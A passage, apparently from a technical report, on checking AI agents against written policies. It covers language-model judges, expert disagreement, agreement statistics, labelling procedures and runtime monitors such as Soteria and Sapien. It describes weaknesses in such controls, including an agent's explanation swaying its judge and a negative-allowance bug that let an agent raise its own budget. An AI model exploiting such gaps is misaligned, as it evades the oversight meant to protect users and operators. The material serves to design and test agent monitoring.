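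**A language model as judge** reads the clause, the surgeon's request and the trace, and decides whether the agent needs the record. It can consider facts that nobody put on a list, such as the sister's reaction to the anaesthetic. It takes seconds and costs little per case. The main sign of failure is a verdict that changes when something irrelevant changes. The hospital can test for this by resubmitting old cases with altered wording, a different model, or the agent's explanation removed. If removing the explanation often turns "allow" into "block", the agent is in effect approving its own access.

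**Referral to a person** is the slowest option, and the only one in which somebody with authority takes responsibility for the particular case. The surgeon knows best whether the psychiatric notes are medically useful, but also wants the notes finished and has no special reason to protect the sister. The hospital's privacy officer might be the better person to ask about her. If whoever is asked approves every request within two seconds, the referral adds delay without adding judgement.

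These treatments work better together than alone. A hard limit can stop obvious abuses, a safe harbour can let routine requests through, and a model or a person can judge the rest, depending on how much harm a mistake would do. The decisions should be recorded with reasons. If the privacy officer has approved ten requests for a relative's anaesthetic history under the same conditions, the hospital can add those conditions to the safe harbour so that the next agent won't need to ask.

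### Reasons and firm rules in Claude's constitution

AI companies face the same drafting choice when they write down how their models should behave. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models was a list of principles. One was to choose the response that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of ...". In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a document that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and leaves Claude to judge how to apply those reasons. It keeps a few firm rules where a mistake would be especially serious, such as a rule against helping someone build a biological weapon.

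The reasoning is close to Hart's. Fixed rules are predictable and violations are easy to spot, but the rules give bad results in situations their writers didn't foresee. So the new constitution uses firm rules where the stakes are highest and exceptions are hardest to justify, and relies on judgement elsewhere. A company could divide its agent's policy the same way. "Never send patient records outside the hospital's systems" can be a firm rule, while "reasonably needed" can be left to judgement, with a sentence explaining the clause's purpose.

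The purpose stated in that extra sentence can determine the outcome of a case. If the purpose is to protect patients' privacy from staff who aren't treating them, the old psychiatric notes are a lesser concern, since the surgeon is treating the patient. If the purpose is to limit what an attacker could steal through the agent, the agent shouldn't load any sensitive notes it doesn't need.

Anthropic uses the constitution in training to shape what the model tends to do. The constitution doesn't check particular tool calls against rules, and a model trained on it can still make mistakes. A hospital that runs its agent on Claude therefore needs its own policy and checks.

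### Language models as judges of vague rules

The best argument for letting a language model judge these clauses is that the alternatives are also poor. Code handles them badly, and Bhat and colleagues say that soft rules such as "respond as soon as possible" make reliable checking even harder. A numerical limit gets unusual cases wrong. People are slow and expensive, and human experts also disagree. A model can at least consider the clause's purpose and the facts of the case, and give reasons that a person can read later.

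A language model's verdict on a clause that calls for judgement can depend on which model is used. He et al. rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as rules and asked five open-weight models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on equal treatment and one on wanting only what benefits humanity, this happened in over 85% of them.

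One dissenter among the five models is enough to count as disagreement, so these figures sound worse than they are. If each model independently gave the minority answer 13% of the time, the panel would fail to agree in half of the conversations (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The two worst rules are more serious, because a disagreement rate of 85% would require each model to dissent about 32% of the time. The conversations were also a random sample, and many presumably had nothing to do with humanity's benefit, so some of the disagreement may have been about how to treat a rule that doesn't apply. A judge of record requests wouldn't have that problem, because the rule would always be relevant.

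*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares several ways of using one list of principles to choose between two responses. In one, a language model reads the whole list and decides. Others determine which response each principle favours, then combine the results with a simple formula. Dong and colleagues report that the methods agreed only 73% of the time, when chance agreement would be about 50%. The principles were the same each time, so the differences came from how each method weighed them. If a policy doesn't rank its rules, the ranking will depend on which model applies it.

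Newer models may be more consistent without being more accurate. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) argues that training on huge amounts of text doesn't prepare models well enough to determine the ordinary meaning of legal language. It cites a study in which GPT-5, with reasoning switched on, gave fairly consistent answers when the researchers reworded the question, but those answers didn't match people's judgements well. GPT-5 is now more than a year old and current models are much more capable, but that may not help much where the rule's owner never decided the question the model is asked to answer.

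He and colleagues found two ways to make the verdicts more consistent. One is to tell the models how to interpret the rule, for example by its literal words or by its purpose. For all five rules they tested this way, the models disagreed most, or nearly so, when given no such guidance. The hospital could tell its judge that a record is "needed" only if the agent can't finish the task without it, or that a record is needed if a careful doctor would want to see it. The literal reading probably blocks the psychiatric notes and the sister's record, while the broader one might allow both. Since the guidance decides the cases, the policy's owner should write it, not the engineer who sets up the judge.

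The other way is to reword the rule. He and colleagues had software revise five rules, and measured how much 12 styles of interpretation disagreed, on a scale from 0 (no disagreement) to 1 (an even split). The software changed a rule to "respect everyone's privacy" and other rights into a rule not to "infringe upon" those rights, and disagreement fell from 0.345 to 0.096. It also changed a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery into a rule that they must not "promote or condone" either, and disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

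Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the rule on torture changed from a duty to oppose it to a ban on promoting it, so a response that describes torture neutrally would violate the original rule but comply with the revised one. The software made the rule easier to apply by reducing what it required, as happened with the hospital corridor rule when a number replaced "well illuminated". He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

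Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to model judges for reasons that would remain even if the models were more consistent. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model picks one. Unlike a court or an agency, a model usually settles the meaning without a named decision-maker, a procedure or a way to appeal, and it applies its choice to every case at once. It also hides which cases are borderline. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that a state law had banned for containing "sex acts", and any yes or no about the Bible conceals how debatable the answer is. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think agreement among all the models might even be worse than disagreement, because the question would seem to have only one answer.

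This objection is strong for school libraries and courts, where the public has a claim to help decide what the words mean. It is weaker for a company's internal policy, since the company may delegate the interpretation of its own rules. The records clause falls between these cases because the hospital wrote it, but it protects patients, who have no say in how a model reads "reasonably" and may never find out how it was read.

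Letting the judge answer "unclear" and give the reasons for each side would partly meet the objection, because borderline cases would stay visible and a person could take over. The hospital could also run several different models and refer every case on which they differ. For rules as open as the worst 20 in He and colleagues' test, that would send more than half of the cases to people, so the hospital would first need to add guidance or a safe harbour. The models can also all make the same mistake, so someone should check a sample of the cases on which they agree.

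For the records clause, a judge model could sort the requests that fall outside the safe harbour. It could refuse those for the 40 strangers' records and send the one for the sister's record to the privacy officer with a short explanation. The model shouldn't make the final decision on opening the sister's record, because nobody can undo a disclosure once the agent has read the file and put it in the surgeon's notes.

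## Setting the standard when experts disagree

To judge an automated checker, someone has to compare its verdicts with the correct ones. An American project sought correct verdicts on building plans from experts who check plans by hand, but their answers differed too much to serve as a standard.

### The AutoCodes trial

AutoCodes was a joint project of Fiatech, a construction technology consortium, and the International Code Council, which writes the model codes that most US communities use. According to ENR's *Making the Case for Automated BIM Review*, the team sent 137 plan sheets for a large Target store to code officials in 13 jurisdictions. The team wanted a baseline of human reviews before running software on the 3D model behind the plans. The officials were to check only access and exits, where the rules mostly set measurable limits, so the organisers expected their reviews to differ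 only slightly.

The International Code Council's *Code Council, Fiatech Partner to Complete First Phase of Automated Code Checking* (2012), in its summary of the automated code-checking project's final report, lists the finding that "review inconsistency is the norm, not the exception". One jurisdiction flagged one issue and another flagged 43, and neither was an outlier because the other counts were spread across the range between them. The team then dropped several planned rounds of adjustments to the software's rules from the first phase.

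Such a spread makes it impossible to score a checker against any one office. If a program flags 20 issues, it has at least 19 false alarms when scored against the office that found one issue, and at least 23 misses when scored against the office that found 43.

The trial can't show who was right, because nobody recorded what each reviewer looked at. "We honestly don't really know what they checked," committee member Bill Gould told ENR. The office that reported one issue may have checked everything and accepted the rest, or it may have skipped most of the rules. Two offices that reported 20 issues each might have had none in common. One reviewer may also have counted the same fault at ten doors as ten issues, while another counted it as one. And if each office reviewed the plans only once, we can't tell whether the counts differ because of the cities or because of the individual reviewers.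 Target had complained of erratic reviews even within a single jurisdiction.

Target and Gould's employer, which sold plan-review software, both had reasons to find fault with manual review, so their explanations call for some caution. But those motives hardly affect a gap as wide as 1 to 43.

The manual checks usually took four or five hours, or about two minutes per sheet, according to ENR's *Minutes, Not Hours*. The software took about a minute in total and found a too-short ramp that every human reviewer had missed. If the organisers had defined the right answer as whatever most officials flagged, they would have scored this correct finding as a false alarm. The software couldn't serve as the standard either, because it wrongly failed a mechanical room. Nobody had labelled the room as mechanical in the model, so the program applied the rules for public spaces.

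### Experts who encode the same rule

People who translate rules into code usually have more time than plan reviewers and leave a written result. They still produce different answers.

Dimyadi and colleagues, the New Zealand team that encoded 22 building documents, included specialists in fire engineering, architecture and software. They gave several of the documents to more than one translator to see how much the results would vary. They compared the versions, picked the ones they preferred and circulated these as templates for similar passages. They also had to build a shared dictionary, because "under" means something different for a drain under a building than for one structural member under another. A second team member then reviewed each translation. Templates make translations consistent, but if a template is based on a misread clause, the mistake will spread to every similar passage.

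Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, measured how much translators differ. Three legally trained research assistants encoded sections of the Australian Copyright Act. In the first week they worked entirely alone. In the second, they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then encoded other sections alone. The researchers compared the results before and after a clean-up, in which they standardised names and tenses and repaired rules that wouldn't run:

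| Average similarity between two coders | Working alone | After agreeing on terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms, as submitted | 4% | 58% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 17% | 39% |

These figures overstate the legal disagreement because they compare the text of the rules. For example, one section gives certain rights in literary works "other than a computer program". One coder wrote this as a condition inside a single rule, while another wrote a separate exception that overrides the main rule. Witt and colleagues accept both as technically sound. Part of the gain from the meeting also came automatically from the shared list of terms the coders left with. With only three coders and different sections each week, the study can't estimate the benefit precisely. For a checker, running every version on the same cases and comparing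 the verdicts would be more informative.

In a speed-limit experiment, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues compared the verdicts of programs written by different people. They gave 52 programmers the speed readings from a car's commute of about an hour and asked each to write, working alone, a program that issues tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every reading above the limit.

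A made-up drive shows how this can happen. A sensor records the car's speed every second, and the car exceeds the 55 mph limit three times: for 40 seconds at up to 57 mph, for 60 seconds at up to 62 mph, and for 20 seconds at up to 58 mph.

| What counts as an offence | Tickets |
| --- | --- |
| Every reading above 55 mph | 120 |
| Every continuous stretch above 55 mph | 3 |
| Every stretch that goes above 60 mph | 1 |
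| Every stretch that goes above 65 mph | 0 |

The programmers in the real experiment didn't all have the same instructions. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that the group told to enforce the letter of the law issued 498 tickets, while the group told to enforce its intent issued one. Much of that gap comes from the instructions rather than from disagreement among the programmers. But a speed limit doesn't normally come with either instruction, so whoever automates it has to choose. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the researchers concluded that someone with actual rule-making authority needs to decide such details. Similarly, if an agent emails a forbidden file to 40 people, the owner of the agent's policy has to decide whether that counts as one violation or 40.

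*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) found that the text of Italy's electoral law doesn't determine a single way of counting. Applied to the 2022 election, different faithful encodings of the law give seats to different people.

Agreement among translators wouldn't prove them right, either. In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), 15 teams turned part of the US Bankruptcy Code into software that tells users how the law applies to them. Six teams paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student, but even they mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law harsher than it is, and they didn't notice. A majority vote among such teams could easily have made a shared mistake the official answer.

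### Four causes of disagreement

Experts can disagree because they read the rule differently, notice different facts, check more or less thoroughly, or use their discretion differently, and each cause needs its own remedy.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, looked for policy violations in recorded runs of agents. In one run, an airline customer moved five reservations from business class to economy, which includes fewer free bags. The policy has no rule for bags already on a reservation when the cabin changes. Under the researchers' automated check, the extra bags should have become chargeable, but the labellers saw no violation. Further discussion among the labellers couldn't have settled the question, because none of them wrote the policy. The remedy is for the policy's owner to choose a reading and add it to the text.

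Experts can disagree because they have different facts. In another run, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the message. The check had access only to a list of permitted recipients, and it flagged the email because her address wasn't on the list. A person who read the whole conversation would have allowed it. Everyone who judges a case should therefore have the same evidence and list the facts they relied on.

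**Different thoroughness.** Experts can also disagree because some check more thoroughly than others, as with the AutoCodes ramp. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for legislation, describes showing lawyers a piece of code with a deliberate bug. Seven were prepared to certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of them spotted the bug. The lawyers were French, the law was American and they had had only two hours of training, so other lawyers might do better. A form that requires an entry for every rule, with "not checked" as an option, would at least show what a reviewer skipped, and planted errors can be used to measure how much reviewers miss. If one reviewer reports that a ramp is too short and 12 have written nothing about it, someone should measure the ramp rather than take a vote, because the 12 may not have checked it.

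**Local discretion.** Reviewers may agree that an action breaks a rule but differ on whether to enforce it. Police often tolerate a few miles per hour over the limit, and red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti et al., 2015) argues that lawmakers expect such leniency when they write laws, so perfect enforcement would change the laws' effect. The remedy is to record separately whether the action broke the rule and whether someone with the authority to waive the rule did so. If reviewers only label the action "fine", a team will build a checker that treats driving a few miles per hour over the limit as legal everywhere.

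To find out which cause is at work, it usually helps to show each reviewer what the other found and ask for a response:

| Response | Probable cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I didn't have that information" | Facts | Give everyone the same evidence |
| "I didn't check that" | Thoroughness | Use a full checklist and planted errors |
| "I saw it, but the rule allows it" | Reading | Ask the rule's owner |
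| "It breaks the rule, but I'd let it go" | Discretion | Record the violation and the waiver separately |

Because records are missing from AutoCodes, we cannot tell how much each of these causes contributed to the gap between 1 and 43. The pace of two minutes per sheet suggests that thoroughness was a large factor, but some officials may also have been applying local customs.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

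The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be misleading when most cases are easy passes. Suppose that two reviewers judge 100 clauses:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 clauses, so their raw agreement is 85%. But two people who passed clauses at random at these rates would agree on about 78.1% of them, because both would pass 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% and both would fail 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56%.

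Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.31 despite the 85% agreement because the reviewers agreed on only five of the 20 clauses that at least one of them failed.

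Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common failures are. If the reviewers had both passed 45 clauses and both failed 40, with the same 15 splits, raw agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be about 0.70. If each reviewer instead failed three clauses out of 100, with no overlap, raw agreement would be 94% and kappa slightly below zero. Anyone who reports kappa should also publish the whole table.

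Recent studies of AI systems show the same effect:

| Who labelled what | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people, policy violations in 30 runs of an office agent (Hua and colleagues) | 90% | 0.52 |
| Those people's agreed labels and a committee of three language models, same runs | 80% | 0.14 |
| Three people, success or failure of 100 agent runs (*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026)) | 89% | 0.78 |
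| Pairs of people, rubric violations in 90 comparisons of chatbot responses (*EUDAIMONIA* (2026)) | 89% | 0.76 |
| A language model and people, same rubric | 87% | 0.71 |

The people in the first and third rows agreed almost equally often, but their kappas are far apart. This is probably mainly because the office agent broke the rules in only five of the 30 runs, by the people's final labels, while 56 of the 100 runs in *MM-ToolSandBox* were failures. Kappa alone doesn't show that the first pair were much worse at the job.

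The kappa of 0.14 is low, but it rests on very few cases. The committee (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) found only one of the five violations that people had identified and flagged two runs that people had passed. If it had found two more of the five, kappa would have risen to 0.52. A sample of 30 is too small to measure agreement on rare violations, so a team should deliberately add runs in which it suspects one. Still, the committee missed four of the five violations, which is a poor result for labels that were going to serve as the standard.

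The model in *EUDAIMONIA* agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But its labellers each judged a response against one assigned violation, which is easier than searching a long trace for breaches of any rule. Grading a whole trace seems to be harder for people too. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three people graded 117 traces on six aspects of the agent's goals, plans and actions. Their reported agreement rates were 0.70 and 0.67 on two sets of traces.

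The choice of standard can also determine whether a checker has made a mistake. One rule requires the office agent to stop and change strategy after more than three identical calls. In one run, the agent reread a document several times around a single edit, and the automated check flagged the run. Hua and colleagues counted this as a false alarm because the model committee had passed the run. But the two people had labelled it a violation, so by their standard the check was right.

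### A procedure for labelling cases

A team that wants a standard for its agent's checker can produce one in six steps:

1. **Separate facts from judgements.** Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, compare a coding agent's files before and after a task to find deletions that nobody requested. Nobody needs to vote on those. Whether the agent read more files than necessary is a judgement, which they leave to a language model.
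2. **Collect independent judgements.** At least two people judge each case rule by rule, without seeing each other's answers or the checker's verdict. They can answer "complies", "violates", "doesn't apply" or "can't tell".
3. **Record the reasons.** Each judgement names the words of the rule and the events in the trace that decided it.
4. **Measure agreement before any discussion.** Afterwards, the labellers' answers are no longer independent.
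5. **Adjudicate by cause.** The labellers correct oversights themselves. A difference in reading goes to the policy's owner, whose decision goes into the policy with a date. If someone waives a violation, the label remains "violates".
6. **Keep a "contested" label.** If informed people still disagree and the owner hasn't decided, the case stays in the set with both sets of reasons.

One of Hua and colleagues' cases shows how this would work. The office agent's policy requires it to read content before sharing it outside the company. A user asks the agent to share a named file with an outside colleague, and the agent does so without opening it. One labeller might answer "violates", citing the words of the rule, while another might answer "complies" because the user had already chosen the file. Their reasons would show that they noticed the same events but read the rule differently, so the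 case would go to the owner.

The owner then has to say what the rule is for. If it exists to stop the agent from sharing the wrong file, the user's choice may be enough. If it also exists to catch confidential passages the user has forgotten, the agent should have opened the file. Until the owner answers, the right label is "contested".

Deleting the cases on which experts disagree leaves a set of easy cases on which almost any checker looks good. Deciding them by majority vote treats an open question as settled, so a checker that sides with the minority is marked wrong. Teams will be tempted to do one or the other because a single label per case makes scoring easier. Contested cases also show the owner which rules to rewrite first, although some will remain contested because the rules use open-textured terms.

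### When nobody has authority over the policy

An official body can have the power to settle a dispute about a building code, as British Columbia's appeal board did in the handrail dispute. For legislation, *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) argues that only the judiciary can give an authentic interpretation, so only the judiciary's interpretation could be a true gold standard for an encoding. Some public bodies also supply worked answers. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes that Mlang, an implementation of the French tax code, passed all 476 usable test cases for 2018 from a set that lawyers wrote for the tax administration.

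An official decision doesn't guarantee a uniform standard. Officials in all 13 AutoCodes jurisdictions had authority over plans, and they gave very different answers. But a builder in any one jurisdiction could at least get a decision and rely on it.

Agents' policies often lack even that. When researchers write or adopt a policy for a benchmark, there may be no airline or hospital to ask what it means, so the labellers' reading becomes the meaning by default. A company can interpret its own policy, but often nobody there has that job. An engineer then settles the question while writing the checker, and another engineer may settle it differently for the next agent. Unless the decisions are published, neither engineer will know what the other decided. Customers or patients affected by a decision usually have nowhere to appeal.

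Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme needs no interpreter because a program settles each claim. The agent's provider deposits money and registers each promise as a program that it can't change afterwards. When a user claims that the agent broke a promise, a verifier runs the program on the recorded trace, and the user receives a fixed payment if the program finds a violation. Both sides can predict the result, which is valuable when money is at stake. But the result stands even where the program is a poor reading of the written policy. A user who asked the agent to share a file could collect a payment because the agent shared it without opening it.

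A company can fill much of this gap by naming one person to interpret each policy. That person shouldn't belong to the team whose agent is under review, because a narrow reading of the policy would make the agent look better. The interpreter should share each decision, with reasons, with everyone who writes or tests a checker, and anyone the decision affects should be able to challenge it. This would still be weaker than an appeal board, because the interpreter works for one of the parties. If a rule protects patients from a hospital's own agent, someone outside the hospital should be able to overrule the interpreter.

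## Checking actions in sequence while the agent works

Even when a rule is clear, the facts are available and experts agree on what the rule means, whether an agent's action complies may depend on what comes before or after it. An agent also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email, the way a designer can redraw a faulty stair before anyone builds it. Checking an agent as it works is therefore more like site inspection, where an inspector looks at components before builders install them, than like plan review.

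### The plan, the next action and the finished trace

A checker can examine the whole plan in advance, each action just before it runs, or the trace once the task is over:

| What the checker examines | What it can catch | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole plan | Steps in the wrong order and required steps that are missing, before anything has happened | Catch departures from the plan, or use facts that only emerge during the task |
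| The next action | A call that breaks a rule, given everything so far | Notice that a required later step will never come |
| The finished trace | Any violation that the record shows, including missing steps and exceeded totals | Prevent the harm |

Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 check before execution, eight during it and six afterwards. The other nine have no defined time for checking. Dantas and colleagues note that most of the 15 that check beforehand need a finite workflow specified in advance, which many agents don't have.

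One way to check a plan before its results are known is to write it with branches. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the plan as a kind of flowchart, and a program verifier checks every path through it. In their example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The plan looks up the booking, cancels it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and otherwise refuses. The verifier doesn't need to know the booking time because it checks both branches. On the cancelling branch, it finds that the plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown, which the policy requires. It rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool, and the model gets the reason and tries again.

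A whole plan doesn't last long in a conversation. Soteria makes a new one at each turn because the customer's reply may change the task.

Plan checking also did little by itself to stop violations. He, Desai and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time on 50 airline tasks:

| Violations across 50 tasks | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
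| With verification | 10 | 24 |
| With ready-made, verified sub-plans as well | 12 | 22 |
| With a monitor on every call as well | 0 | 0 |

Some plans never passed verification, and the agent could depart from those that did. The zero violation counts are weak evidence that the agent followed the airline's policy, though, because the monitor blocks any call that breaks one of the formulas the researchers use to count violations. A nonzero count would have meant a fault in the software. The researchers also corrected some of the formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

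The plan is more useful for checking duties that come later. One of Soteria's rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor that only blocks calls can't enforce this rule, because the agent breaks it by failing to make a call. Soteria checks that every successful path through the plan includes the reading step, and looks for unmet duties again when the agent finishes.

Until then, the right verdict on such a duty is "unknown", because the fact doesn't exist yet, whereas somebody could have entered the missing riser count. Bhat and colleagues define their rules as satisfied, violated or unknown on the trace so far. They let the model keep working while most checks run, and make it wait only before a call that would change something.

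A verified plan also gives the agent a way to continue when the monitor blocks a call. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best of the four alternatives that He, Desai and colleagues tested. Soteria cost 80 cents per task, and that alternative cost 34 cents.

### A fresh confirmation for every write

The hospital policy's rule 5.1 requires the user's confirmation before the agent writes to a patient's record. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, shows how easily a checker can get this rule wrong. Let *c* mean "the user confirms" and *w* "the agent writes", with one event per step. An obvious first attempt is

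¬*w* W *c*,

where *p* W *q* means that *p* holds at every step until *q* happens, or for ever if *q* never does. So the formula says "no write before a confirmation". After the first confirmation it says nothing more. A doctor who approves one order at nine in the morning has, by this formula, approved every order the agent places for the rest of the session.

The version that needs a new confirmation each time is

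(¬*w* W *c*) ∧ G(*w* → N(¬*w* W *c*)).

G means "at every step" and N means "from the next step, if there is one". In words, there is no write before the first confirmation, and after every write there is no other until the user confirms again. The two formulas give different verdicts on short traces:

| Trace | No write before a confirmation | Fresh confirmation each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| write | fail | fail |
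| confirm, write | pass | pass |
| confirm, write, write | pass | fail |
| confirm, write, confirm, write | pass | pass |
| confirm, confirm, write, write | pass | fail |

The last row may be too strict, since most hospitals would probably be satisfied if the doctor approved two different orders and the agent then placed both. Applying the second formula separately to each content *x* solves this, with *cₓ* meaning "the user confirms *x*" and *wₓ* meaning "the agent writes *x*". A "yes" to a list of three changes then permits one write of each.

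It also closes a gap in the Datalog version of the rule from the section on translation. That version checked that the write matched what the doctor had confirmed, but it never marked the confirmation as used, so the agent could have placed the same order twice after one "yes". *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks tool calls with the proof assistant Lean, ties a confirmation to the exact proposal and to the version of the records at that moment, and lets the agent use it only once. If the patient's record changes between the doctor's "yes" and the write, the doctor has to confirm again.

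Some policy languages have only the weaker form built in. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a "Before" condition, which holds if the agent has called a certain tool at least once earlier in the trace. This works for logging in, which a customer does once, but not for confirmations. It can also fail in the paper's own example, which requires an agent to open a file before reading it. An agent that opens the file, closes it and then tries to read it still meets the condition.

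How a policy clause is read can greatly change an agent's measured behaviour. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, recorded an airline agent that ran without any enforcement. On the strict reading of the policy's confirmation clause, 66.3% of its calls that changed something broke a rule, compared with 36.8% on a reading that lets one confirmation cover a batch of changes. Enforcing the strict reading would also have blocked five of the six calls to one tool in runs that completed the task, mainly because earlier writes had used up the confirmation.

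Somebody also has to decide whether the agent may retry a failed write on the same confirmation. The Cedar rules of Mondl and colleagues forbid repeating a failed write to a patient's record because the first attempt may have taken effect despite the error message.

### Limits that only the sequence can break

Suppose a company lets its agent spend at most $200 per payment and $500 per day. The agent makes three payments of $180 in one day. Each is under $200, but together they come to $540, which is over the daily limit.

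A stateless policy, which decides from the request alone, can enforce the first limit but not the second. The first and third requests may be identical, with the same recipient and amount, yet the policy has to allow one and deny the other. For the same reason, it can't enforce the confirmation rule.

The daily limit needs a running total. For a new payment of amount *a* at time *t*, the condition is

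*a* + Σ *aᵢ* ≤ 500,

where the sum covers the payments made in the 24 hours before *t*. Even this involves a choice. If "per day" means a calendar day, the agent can spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. The policy's owner should say which is meant.

A stateless engine can still apply the rule if another program keeps the total and sends it with each request. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) compares its stateful checker with Open Policy Agent, a stateless policy engine, and finds that the engine can't enforce limits over time without that help. Mondl and colleagues use a similar arrangement, in which a separate program sets a flag for Cedar to read.

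Giving each check the total spent so far is not enough when several agents share a budget. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives an example in which a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit from different accounts. Each check correctly passes because the total is still 9 when it runs, but the two transfers bring the total to 11. To prevent this, the software has to make the check and the transfer a single indivisible step, or reserve the credit as soon as the check passes.

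Human approval makes the gap longer. If a manager takes an hour to approve a transfer, other agents may have spent the budget by then. Peng either reserves the money while the manager decides or repeats the check afterwards, in which case an approved transfer can still fail.

When an agent hands work to another agent, a further check is needed to keep the two from spending the same money. *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for coordinating agents, subtracts the helper's allowance from the budget of the agent that hands over the work. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by assigning one to a helper. The developers fixed this in the next version.

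### Policies that remember

Building checkers rarely need to record past events, because all the information in a finished design is available at once. Researchers have built several systems that track what has happened while an agent works. These systems differ mainly in whether they store facts, permitted sequences of actions or unmet duties.

*LedgerAgent* (2026) records each successful tool result in a structured ledger. It uses the ledger to check any call that would change something, so the agent can't act on an outdated or misremembered version of a booking.

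*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that stores permitted sequences of calls. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that one task. If the user asks for a refund to whoever sent money last week, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first, and then lets it send money only to a sender and in an amount from that list. The software turns the policy into an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted moves, and denies any call that is not a permitted move from the current state.

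To measure the value of this memory, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy left any way to achieve the attacker's goal. They compared their policies with simple lists of permitted tools:

| Attacks that the policy ruled out | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, short tasks | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks | 32% | 65% |

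The AgentDojo figures cover four models, and the Toolathlon figures cover one, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The difference is larger on Toolathlon, where the attacks used tools that the task needed. Agents under Sapien completed almost as many tasks as unrestricted ones. Some failures came from writing a policy before seeing the data. In one, the policy specified "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". For a task such as "do what's on my to-do list", Sapien leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in once the agent has fetched the list.

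The in-car assistant of Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, works out unmet duties. One rule in the car maker's policy says that an assistant that turns on the air conditioning must also close any window that is more than 20% open. A language model translates the policy once into rules that a program can run. The assistant then drafts its actions, and the program does the following before any of them reach the car:

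1. It takes the latest window positions, for example 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%.
2. It simulates the actions in the draft. Here the draft only turns on the air conditioning, so the positions stay the same.
3. It lists the actions that the policy still requires. The first two windows are over 20%, so the assistant has to close the driver's and the passenger's.
4. It returns the missing calls to the assistant, ready to copy into the next draft.

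The simulation matters when the draft itself causes the violation. If the assistant proposes opening all the windows to 50% and turning on the air conditioning, the violation might appear only in the simulated window positions, not the current ones. Once the draft includes the calls that close the windows, the simulation shows that the assistant doesn't need to add anything else.

Another 25 checks test, for example, whether every identifier in a call appeared in an earlier tool result, and whether the driver said "yes" where the policy requires it. A language model reviews the uncertain findings but can't overrule the certain ones. A check that crashes reports nothing, so it can't stop the action. That is probably acceptable for a rule about windows and air conditioning, but it would be risky for a rule that protects the driver's safety.

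Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system in a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each, using Claude Opus 4.8. The results were modest:

| | With the checks | Organisers' baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved in all three attempts | 16 | 15 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 20 |
| Tokens per attempt | 362,000 | 82,000 |
| Seconds per turn | 19.2 | 3.2 |

A difference of one task in 30 could easily be chance, and a driver would notice a 19-second wait. The system did best when code could look up the right answer, such as whether a tool exists. It did worst on ambiguous requests, since code can check that the assistant asked a question but not whether it needed to. Bouchekir and colleagues attribute most of the inconsistency to the assistant, which writes a different draft each time, and to tasks that none of the compiled rules covered.

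### False alarms over a long task

A long task gives a checker many chances to be wrong. Suppose that an agent takes 20 actions and the checker tests each of them against ten rules, which makes 200 checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

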